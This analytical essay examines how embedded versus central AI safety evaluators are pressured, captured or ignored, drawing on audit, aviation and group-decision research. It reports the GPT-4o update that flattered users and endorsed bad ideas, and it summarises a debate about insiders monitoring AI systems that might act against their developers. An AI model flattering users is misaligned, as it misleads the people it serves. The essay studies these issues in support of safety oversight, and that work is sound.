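Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, looked more closely at how people with different jobs come to agree. They spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies, 17 in individual interviews and 12 in workshops, with some in both. Much of the practitioners' work was translating between specialties. One product manager turned regular team meetings into joint reviews, in which engineers and product staff went through the model's false alarms and missed cases and worked out what each kind of error meant for a user. A data scientist in health care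 and user researchers wrote a glossary that explained statistical measures of fairness through situations a patient might face. Managers rarely noticed how much effort this took. One engineer wrote a short course on fairness in her spare time, and her company later gave it to every new employee.

Another data scientist had designed a checklist for spotting racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. The company did require every product team to answer ten questions about privacy before a launch. The data scientist made friends with the privacy team and added some questions about fairness to the form. Product teams couldn't launch without filling it in, so nobody had to persuade them. People from elsewhere in the company then began getting in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

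The story shows what an insider can do, but the insider's attempts at persuasion had already failed. Another team's compulsory procedure worked instead. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior managers to pay for a proper fairness review. A form can also make a team think about a question without making it act on the answer.

Two later studies suggest that offering optional help from outside achieves less. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes central teams that gave semi-independent business units toolkits, templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. Staff were more likely to use the ones built into software they already worked with. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at a technology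 organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI procedures. They came to see the resistance of the intended users as a more pressing problem than refining the tools, though they studied only one organisation.

### Where persuasion runs out

An embedded evaluator might win over her product manager and still fail to delay a launch, because the product manager may not be able to delay it either. The product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* thought that they upheld standards set by more senior people and that the big ethical decisions belonged higher up, although other staff tend to regard product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships.

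The study combined 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people in product-management jobs, and it distinguishes what they can do alone from what needs backing. A product manager can protect private data or ask what a model learned from without anyone's permission. Audits, attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving, and launch delays need money, specialists or approval from above. About 47 per cent of survey respondents had taken steps on privacy, but only 14 per cent had tried to provoke failures. Respondents who reported committed leaders had about two to four times the odds of adopting each practice. The data are self-reported, and companies that care about safety may simply have both better leaders and better practices, though the pattern fits what the interviewees described.

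A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of somebody's launch. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held to discuss their findings, several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system, with no one able to override the veto for other reasons. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they weren't a neutral sample. But many of them knew the work, and they evidently didn't think good relationships were enough.

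The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Several report that leaders resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The review also found progress since 2019, with more specialised jobs and more routine testing. It concludes that responsible-AI work lasts longer when companies build it into their ordinary product reviews and launch checks.

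This literature relies heavily on interviews. The reviewers counted 106 studies that used them and only two that ran controlled experiments. People who struggled to be heard may remember that better than the times a colleague simply agreed. Most of the studies predate chatbots or ignore them, and the reviewers single out OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that need more research. None of the interview studies compares similar product teams with and without an embedded specialist, so they can't settle how much embedding helps. They do establish fairly well that safety work depends heavily on goodwill, which gets scarcer as the launch date approaches.

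### Safety professionals in heavy industry

Industrial companies have employed safety staff for much longer, and those staff face a similar problem because they advise the managers who run a site but usually don't command them. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Benefactor or burden*, interviewed safety professionals at an energy company about how they saw their own role. The interviewees relied on both relationships and formal authority for influence, and they needed to be good with people as well as technically competent. An episode of the researchers' podcast, The Safety of Work's *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, describes the tension between these demands: "We value belonging and involvement, but we also require authority."

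Being close to a team can conflict with stopping its work. An adviser who drinks coffee with the maintenance crew hears about the loose guard rail, but if she then shuts the job down, the crew may not tell her about the next one.

The same three researchers later observed safety professionals at work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019). The professionals concentrated on paperwork, on demonstrating that the company took safety seriously, and on encouraging others to care about it. It was harder for them to change the physical conditions of the work. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the managers' objectives took priority.

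That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes relationships will be enough. AI companies may be a somewhat better setting, because an evaluator who can program can change the product herself, whereas a safety adviser at a power station can't rebuild a turbine. But the evaluator has that advantage only while she writes code. An embedded specialist who spends her days filling in risk assessments is in much the same position as the people Provan and colleagues watched.

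### Security reviews

Software security is a closer comparison, since it involves the same sort of companies and often the same product managers. In *Security Mismatch* (2023), Phil Vachon, who leads the information security programme in the office of Bloomberg's chief technology officer, criticises his own profession. He writes that when a central team reviews products one after another, it tends to be short of people and have a growing queue. The reviewers see a product late and send back a list of faults without saying which are the worst, so the developers, already behind schedule, have to guess which ones matter. The reviewers also underestimate the work they are asking for, because a change that looks simple to them may affect dozens of other parts of the system.

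Vachon illustrates this with an invented scene. A developer is reading the list of faults to a product manager on a video call when she interrupts to ask whether the security team is actually stopping them from shipping. Without waiting long for an answer, she tells him to ship it, saying the board cares more about revenue, and leaves the call. Vachon thinks anyone who has built products at a larger company has experienced something similar.

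Many software companies have tried to fix the problem by placing security specialists in product teams, or by training one developer in each team to do the job part-time. Under the development process Microsoft made compulsory in 2004, its central security team assigned an adviser to a product at the start, while the design could still change. The adviser could say which risks were serious and help the developers plan for them. But the central team also ran a final security review before release, presumably because Microsoft expected some product teams to disregard their adviser.

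Microsoft built Windows Server 2003 under an early form of the process, and reported less than half as many serious security bulletins in the product's first year as in the first year of Windows 2000. The advisers can't be credited with the whole drop, because the company also retrained its engineers and introduced new tools. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that early advice and a late check serve different purposes.

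Security specialists can demonstrate a serious flaw by breaking in, an advantage that AI safety staff often lack. An evaluator who thinks that a chatbot has become manipulative may have only some transcripts and her own unease as evidence.

### What ten employees could get done

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safeguards organisation Redwood Research, considered what ten employees could achieve at a rushed AI company where nobody else takes seriously the danger that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. He assumed that people at this company could mostly do what they like as long as they do the work themselves. But the ten would have little political capital, and the best they could manage would be to make tolerating them easier than firing them.

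Their safety measures therefore have to place little burden on everyone else, because the company will remove any measure that makes another team's work harder. For this reason, Shlegeris favours measures whose complicated parts stay within the small team. The ten can build as elaborate a monitoring system as they like, provided their colleagues hardly notice it. He thought ten such people could substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful about it.

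Rohin Shah disagreed in the discussion below *Ten people on the inside*. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anybody's work harder. Products at a large company consist of many connected systems, and changing one tends to disturb the others. Even asking a colleague how something works takes up the colleague's time. Another commenter agreed and added that engineers typically get a system just about working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shlegeris's side replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah allowed one likely exception, checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. That would slow down few people, and the ten could make it more welcome by producing analyses that the company wanted anyway.

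They also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris imagined about 3 per cent of the company's total. Dividing it equally among researchers would give the ten about 1 per cent, since the company might have around 1,000. Shlegeris's side argued for more than that because the company would grant some obviously reasonable requests. Shah argued for less, perhaps 0.3 per cent, because safety work needs less computing power than training new models and the company would presumably value it less than its other researchers' work. Another commenter thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, since that promise was to be spread over four years.

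At a company with 500,000 AI chips, the three estimates come to 15,000, 5,000 and 1,500 chips, a tenfold range. But Shah thought that people could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent of the chips, so the gap matters less than its size suggests. The more important disagreement is about other people's time, which the ten can't get by asking for a budget.

If the ten people work together in a separate team, other teams own nearly everything they want to change. If one of them works on the product, some of the systems are hers, and much of the work of changing them falls to her, which she is willing to do. On the other hand, ten people in ten teams would find it hard to build the kind of elaborate shared monitoring that Shlegeris has in mind. He and Shah were also both discussing what such people could add to a company's systems, and neither supposed that they could stop it from releasing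 a model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of releasing a model despite doubts among people close to it. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with nearly everything, including some plainly bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

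According to that explanation, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in a trial seemed to like it.

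OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before a launch, a practice it called a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their suspicion. It relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

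The testers seem to have had most of the advantages embedding is supposed to provide. OpenAI described them as experienced model designers, so they knew the work and presumably knew the people. They tried the model before the launch, noticed something was wrong and told their colleagues. It isn't public whom they reported to or how hard they pressed, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept them away from the model or failed to hear their concerns.

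"Slightly off" is a weak objection, because testers probably feel that way about most new models, and a company that stopped every launch over it would release very little. There was a better opportunity to raise the problem earlier. OpenAI said that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and that it had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, whose work wasn't yet part of the launch process. If one of those researchers had been working with the people who added the thumbs-up ratings, she could have suggested a sycophancy test while they were still designing the change. Writing a few hundred test conversations might have taken her a week, and she would then have had her own test results to bring to the launch discussion.

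OpenAI drew a similar lesson. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the other measurements looked good. It was trying to use formal rules to give the testers' opinion the weight that their standing with colleagues hadn't given it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later, the objectors had test results to support them, so that decision doesn't show whether the testers' judgement alone would now be enough to stop a launch.

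Informal influence is therefore stronger over how a company builds a product than over whether the product ships. During development, an embedded researcher mostly needs the agreement of a few colleagues who know her and understand her point. A launch decision involves executives who have never met her, a date that other departments have planned around, and figures that may all support launching. She can still affect that decision, but mainly by working months earlier to get the right test into the results the executives will read.

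## How dependence on a product team discourages objection

An evaluator who joins a product team works with colleagues who know her and listen to her, but she also reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, sets her pay and decides what she works on. That manager can penalize her for objecting. Months of working towards the launch can also change what she thinks is worth objecting to, and if the manager assigns her other work, she may never run the test that would have revealed a problem.

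### Who pays the inspector

Korbak and his two colleagues at OpenAI were dismissed, but that is the extreme case. A smaller bonus or a dull assignment is a more common risk, and nobody has run an experiment on how such risks affect AI evaluators. The best causal evidence comes from research on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so a strict auditor can expect to lose customers.

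For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half, roughly, of 473 plants. For two years, each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits, and in the second year the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the samples.

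Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, but when the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent of the readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

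The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

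The trial can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a plant could keep looking for a lenient one.

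Unlike these auditors, an AI evaluator draws a salary, so her manager can't quickly replace her with a cheaper evaluator who will approve the product. Colleagues can also rerun her tests, and inventing results could end her career. But she has only one employer, while an auditor who loses one plant has other customers. Her report also goes to that employer rather than to a regulator that can have a factory's electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

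Outright fabrication therefore seems unlikely at an AI company, but the evaluator makes many smaller choices, such as how many conversations to test and whether to write that the assistant gives dangerous advice "sometimes" or "rarely". Even if her manager says nothing, she may remember who decides her bonus when she makes these choices.

The auditors in the trial visited the same kinds of plants as before and took the same samples, so the trial changed their dependence on the people they were checking without changing their distance from the work. It is therefore better evidence for paying embedded evaluators centrally, as in the mixed arrangement, than for moving them out of product teams. To copy the trial's other measures, a company could have a second group repeat a fifth of each evaluator's tests.

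### How a role changes an honest opinion

Suppose four of the nine dangerous answers about blood thinners are debatable, because the assistant agreed that the user could stop taking the drug but also suggested asking a doctor. The failure rate is 4.5 per cent if the evaluator counts them and 2.5 per cent if she leaves them out. She could choose the lower figure simply because it seems right to her, without fearing for her bonus.

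*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested how a professional's role affects judgements like this. The study gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. The auditors gained nothing by approving the accounts, and they had just signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

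The researchers then recruited members of the public to play the buyer and seller of a company, each with an adviser. Everyone read the same information. After giving their public advice, the advisers privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth, and earned extra money if their estimate was close to a panel of experts' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers realised that their role might have swayed them, but underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

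Some of the advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some only the chance of more work from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. In another experiment, some advisers chatted with their client about hobbies for a few minutes and others never met theirs, which also made no significant difference. Being on a client's side was apparently enough to bias the advisers. But each experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among six conditions, and a short chat creates a much weaker tie than a year of working together on shared deadlines. A longer relationship could well add to the bias.

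Over that year, the evaluator may gradually adopt the aims and assumptions of the people she oversees, a process usually called capture. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call a similar process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. On a product team, the evaluator hears every week, perhaps correctly, that users hate being refused an answer, that a rival's assistant is worse, and that the last safety filter broke something. After a year, she may no longer think that an occasional dangerous answer is a good reason to delay a launch.

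Capture is hard to recognise because it resembles learning. An evaluator who drops an objection may have learned from product staff that it was wrong, which is one of the benefits of working with them, or she may have grown used to the problem. Neither she nor her manager can easily tell which. A partial check would be to give a sample of her transcripts to someone who doesn't know which product they came from or when it launches.

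Financial incentives seem to have mattered a good deal in Gujarat, but in the laboratory the advisers still had a large bias when offered a bonus for accuracy. This may be because the pollution auditors must often have known that the numbers they reported were false, whereas the advisers believed their own estimates. If so, paying an evaluator from a central budget should help most when she is afraid to report a result, and less when she has convinced herself that the result doesn't matter. In the second case, it may be more useful to change whom she thinks she is working for.

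### Boeing's delegated engineers

Some engineers at the aircraft maker Boeing have had to judge their own employer's product. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work. The company has held this authority since 2009, and by 2024 the unit that exercised it had more than 1,000 members.

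In November 2016, while the FAA was considering whether to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf about pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes them. More than 520 people took part, and 39 per cent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the committee's investigation, add in a letter to colleagues that 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

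Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both a Boeing expert and an FAA representative. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he emphasised that 97 per cent of employees understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That figure reflects well on the training, but an engineer who understands the process may still be afraid to use it.

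Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, an automatic system called MCAS relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing engineers had asked in June 2016 whether pilots would have trouble with repeated activation of the system, but according to a House Transportation Committee report, their colleagues largely dismissed the concerns or didn't deal with them adequately. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed the crashes on poor technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak supervision by an FAA that the company had captured.

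The committee also found several instances in which delegated engineers failed to tell the FAA important information about the aircraft. Some of them had raised concerns inside Boeing, the committee notes in a passage quoted by AirInsight. This is roughly what one would expect from people whose colleagues and careers are at the company rather than the regulator. Still, the survey can't show that pressure on these engineers caused the crashes, because it records the pressure they felt and not which approvals they gave because of it. An engineer under no pressure could also have made the same mistaken assumptions about pilots.

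Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit. Boeing later changed the unit's reporting lines, and the unit is now part of an organisation under its chief aerospace safety officer. On paper, this is close to the mixed arrangement.

Congress had meanwhile ordered an outside review. A panel of experts conducted more than 250 interviews and examined over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024. The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some members of the unit said their bosses had begun to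 treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

The change was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the company's yearly assessment of that engineer's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the unit were working, and Boeing didn't provide any.

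Protecting the engineers from interference also made some employees reluctant to discuss with each other whether a design met the rules, because others might treat a heated discussion as interference. A company that shields its evaluators from pressure may likewise make it harder for colleagues to talk to them, and lose some of the benefit of putting them in the product team.

The FAA's September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which are for Boeing alone. The agency said that it and Boeing were working through them.

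If an AI company has its embedded evaluators report to the head of safety, Boeing's experience suggests asking who writes their appraisals, who ranks them when the company is cutting jobs, and when they last spoke to their new boss. The evaluators would also be in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers, who acted for a regulator and whose approval the company needed.

### Which risks anyone studies

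A product manager can also prevent an objection without discouraging anyone from speaking, by filling the evaluator's schedule with other tests. Suppose she has ten working weeks in a quarter. The team asks her to find out how often the assistant invents facts, whether it can keep a secret, and why it refuses harmless requests. These are all sensible things to test, but together they take eleven weeks. She never gets to the long medical conversations, so she has no dangerous result to report.

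Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for gaps in what companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. Such research made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent). But the companies' safety work was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release, and they left most research on bias to the universities.

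The researchers also searched the papers' titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once a model is in use. Only 4 per cent of company papers covered any of these risks, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. Papers with authors in several places counted partly towards each total.

| Topic | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
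| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 |

Medical settings appear in about 0.6 per cent of the company papers and 1.5 per cent of the university papers. Accuracy appears in 1.6 per cent of the company papers and 0.8 per cent of the university papers. One would expect this if commercial priorities shaped the research, because customers notice when an assistant gets facts wrong. None of the papers on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with a chatbot.

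These numbers are small, and a search for words like "hospital" and "clinician" will miss a paper on medical advice that uses neither. The study also covers only what companies published. A company may have tested its assistant's medical advice thoroughly without publishing the results, and Strauss and colleagues think companies have good reason to keep quiet about harm that could lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, so a company can study a topic and still leave it out of the tests that decide a launch.

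The data don't show whether the gaps depend on where researchers work. Strauss and colleagues cite another source for the claim that company research teams have become closely integrated with product teams, but they didn't record which authors belonged to a product team or compare their papers with those of a central team. They suggest other causes, including commercial incentives across the whole company and a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from future AI. A central safety team could easily share that interest and also neglect research on medical advice.

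One result counts slightly against the theory that integration narrows research. Staff who work on a product see what its users complain about, so one might expect integrated researchers to publish more about products in use, but the companies published little. Universities have no product managers, yet they devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to these risks, probably in part because outsiders can't get the data. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after a reorganisation and include their unpublished work. Without such a test, the idea that product teams narrow the choice of risks is plausible but much less well supported than the idea that pay affects what people report.

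### Whether the pressure only moves up

Moving an evaluator to a central safety team transfers control of their pay from the product manager to someone else. The head of that team reports to an executive, who reports to a chief executive with investors to satisfy, so the move may only shift the pressure up a level. Similar doubts apply to risk managers placed in bank divisions and to NASA safety staff funded by the programmes they oversee.

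The 737 MAX partly supports this reply. The FAA's own technical experts didn't work for Boeing, and Boeing had no say over their pay. Yet Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) relays the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". Four years later, interviewees told the FAA panel that FAA managers had in some cases made agreements with Boeing that overrode the specialists without consulting them. These experts were far outside the product manager's control, but their own managers gave in to Boeing.

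Access to senior people didn't guarantee a hearing inside Boeing either. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, told the general manager of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were creating safety risks, and that production should pause. When Pierson said that the armed forces would stop in such circumstances, the general manager answered, by Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired that August, and after the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and every member of the board. He says the board never replied. There is no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash, so his warning may not have been the most important one, but the board could hardly have known that at the time.

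The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual executive bonus for 2022. An evaluator who reports to an executive paid on similar terms is no longer under pressure from one manager's launch date, but the executive may still care more about deliveries than about safety.

Even so, it matters whether the pressure comes from a product manager or a chief executive. A product manager may be responsible for a single launch, whereas a chief executive also has to think about lawsuits, regulators and the company's other products. If a launch causes harm after the product manager has moved to a new job, the chief executive could still face serious consequences. A product manager can also ask an evaluator on the team to soften a report before anyone outside the team has read it. If she has already sent it to a central team, an executive who wants to overrule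 her has to reject a written finding that other people know about, and some executives will hesitate to do that.

Centralising the staff also changes how many people one bad manager can silence. If a company has eight product teams, each with its own evaluator, and three of the team managers punish objections, three evaluators learn to keep quiet and five can still speak. If all eight evaluators report to one head of safety who protects them, they can all speak. If that person instead wants to please the chief executive, perhaps none of them can. Their ability to object then depends on one appointment, and they can lose it even after years of protection if the head of safety leaves or the chief executive changes.

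An outside organisation avoids some of this, but it isn't automatically independent. If an AI company can choose which assessors to invite back after a pilot like OpenAI's, those assessors face some of the same pressure as the pollution auditors of Gujarat, who knew they could lose the next year's work if they wrote a strict report.

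## How warnings are combined or lost between teams

An evaluator with secure pay and a manager who wants the truth may still have nothing alarming to report, because she has seen only a small part of the evidence and her colleagues have the rest. The company will then recognise a serious fault only if someone puts the parts together.

### Five weak signs

Suppose five safety staff test different parts of a new assistant. Each initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that releasing it would be unsafe, then gets one odd result that is twice as likely if the release is unsafe as if it is safe. The five results are independent, meaning that no two come from the same test or the same quirk of the software.

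A 5 per cent chance that the release is unsafe is the same as odds of 1 to 19. A warning sign that is twice as likely if the release is unsafe as if it is safe doubles those odds to 2 to 19. Each of the five, knowing only her own result, should therefore put the chance at about 9.5 per cent. If they share all five results, the odds double five times, to 32 to 19, and the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

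Now suppose the company delays any release that it thinks has more than a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe.

| What the group has in front of it | Chance that the release is unsafe | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One sign | 9.5% | Release |
| Two independent signs | 17% | Release |
| Three independent signs | 29.6% | Release |
| Four independent signs | 46% | Delay |
| Five independent signs | 63% | Delay |
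| One test result that all five people have read | 9.5% | Release |

The company makes opposite decisions from the same evidence depending on who talks to whom. It releases the assistant if two of the five miss the meeting.

A manager who phones all five has to ask what they found, because collecting their opinions doesn't help. If she asks whether they would delay the launch, all five will honestly say no, and the average of their estimates is still 9.5 per cent.

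The last row matters for central safety teams. Five people who sit together and read the same dashboard know no more than one person reading it, so a bigger group helps only if its members have looked in different places. They also need to report tests that found nothing. Suppose an odd result turns up 80 per cent of the time in an unsafe assistant and 40 per cent of the time in a safe one. If four testers get the odd result and the fifth reports a clean one, the chance that the assistant is unsafe drops to about 22 per cent, and the launch should go ahead. If the fifth tester doesn't report the clean result, the others will delay the launch unnecessarily.

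Nobody at an AI company knows these numbers so exactly, and real signs usually overlap. With more overlap, pooling adds less.

### Why a meeting isn't enough

The obvious remedy is for the five to meet. Psychologists have tested this with "hidden profiles", problems in which all the facts together favour one option but the facts each person holds favour another.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to his rivals' four and no more bad points than they had. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83 per cent of the groups chose him. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member read a different pair, so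 together they knew all eight. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

Some of the groups had also received a flattering picture of Candidate B, and discussion made their judgement worse, raising support for B from 61 per cent of members to 75 per cent. The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Even so, after the discussion members remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, most of which they had already read, but hardly any more of his faults.

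Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. A launch meeting is therefore more likely to cover the headline test scores, which everyone has seen, than an odd transcript that only one person has seen. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer.

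In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile experiments, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose information was split among their members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even after sharing all the facts, because people judge a new fact by the opinion they had before the discussion.

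The participants were mostly students with little at stake, and the experimenters designed the task to mislead them, whereas evaluators are paid to look for problems and can run more tests. So we can't use these experiments to estimate how often a real safety team would miss something, but they make it hard to believe that moving people into one team is enough by itself.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information it discussed, meaning facts known to just one member. A chair should therefore probably spend meeting time on those facts. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of this research, recommends asking people to recall what they know before the meeting, which makes them more likely to mention facts that nobody else has.

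It helps if the people combining warnings know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member held different clues, whereas groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. This gives some support for keeping safety staff in regular contact, through either a central team or the central function in a mixed arrangement, since they will usually have different information.

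Stasser and Titus expected groups divided between the two weaker candidates to talk more thoroughly and discover that A was the strongest, but those groups did no better. When information was split among members, all seven groups that chose A had at least two members who favoured him from the start. An evaluator with an unpopular finding may therefore need to convince one colleague before the meeting begins.

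A formal procedure can supply the disagreement. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more facts of both kinds than groups left to talk freely. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. This is a drawback for safety staff who will need the same engineers' help later. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish how much information a group works through from how one-sidedly it does so. A devil's advocate helps make the discussion less one-sided, while a longer meeting might only help the group get through more information.

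### Three requests for the same pictures

The space shuttle Columbia reached orbit on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw on film that a large piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of the damage, but the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit. People working on the mission asked for such pictures three times, according to the accident investigators' account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

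The head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, for pictures. Four days later a contractor's manager, whose staff were helping to analyse the strike, phoned another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, and asked what it would take to get them. On the same day the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike, agreed that its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, should request pictures. He sent the request to his own engineering division instead of up the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers thought the engineers would like the pictures but the mission didn't need them.

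Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department informally, and Austin stressed that he was only gathering information. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and tried to find out who needed the pictures. She asked three senior colleagues and a flight director, who all said they had no requirement for any, but she didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

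The engineers heard that the answer was no and assumed it was a reply to Rocha, but it was partly a reply to Hale's call, which the photo analysts had prompted. A manager had also told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", which the engineers couldn't demonstrate without the pictures. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

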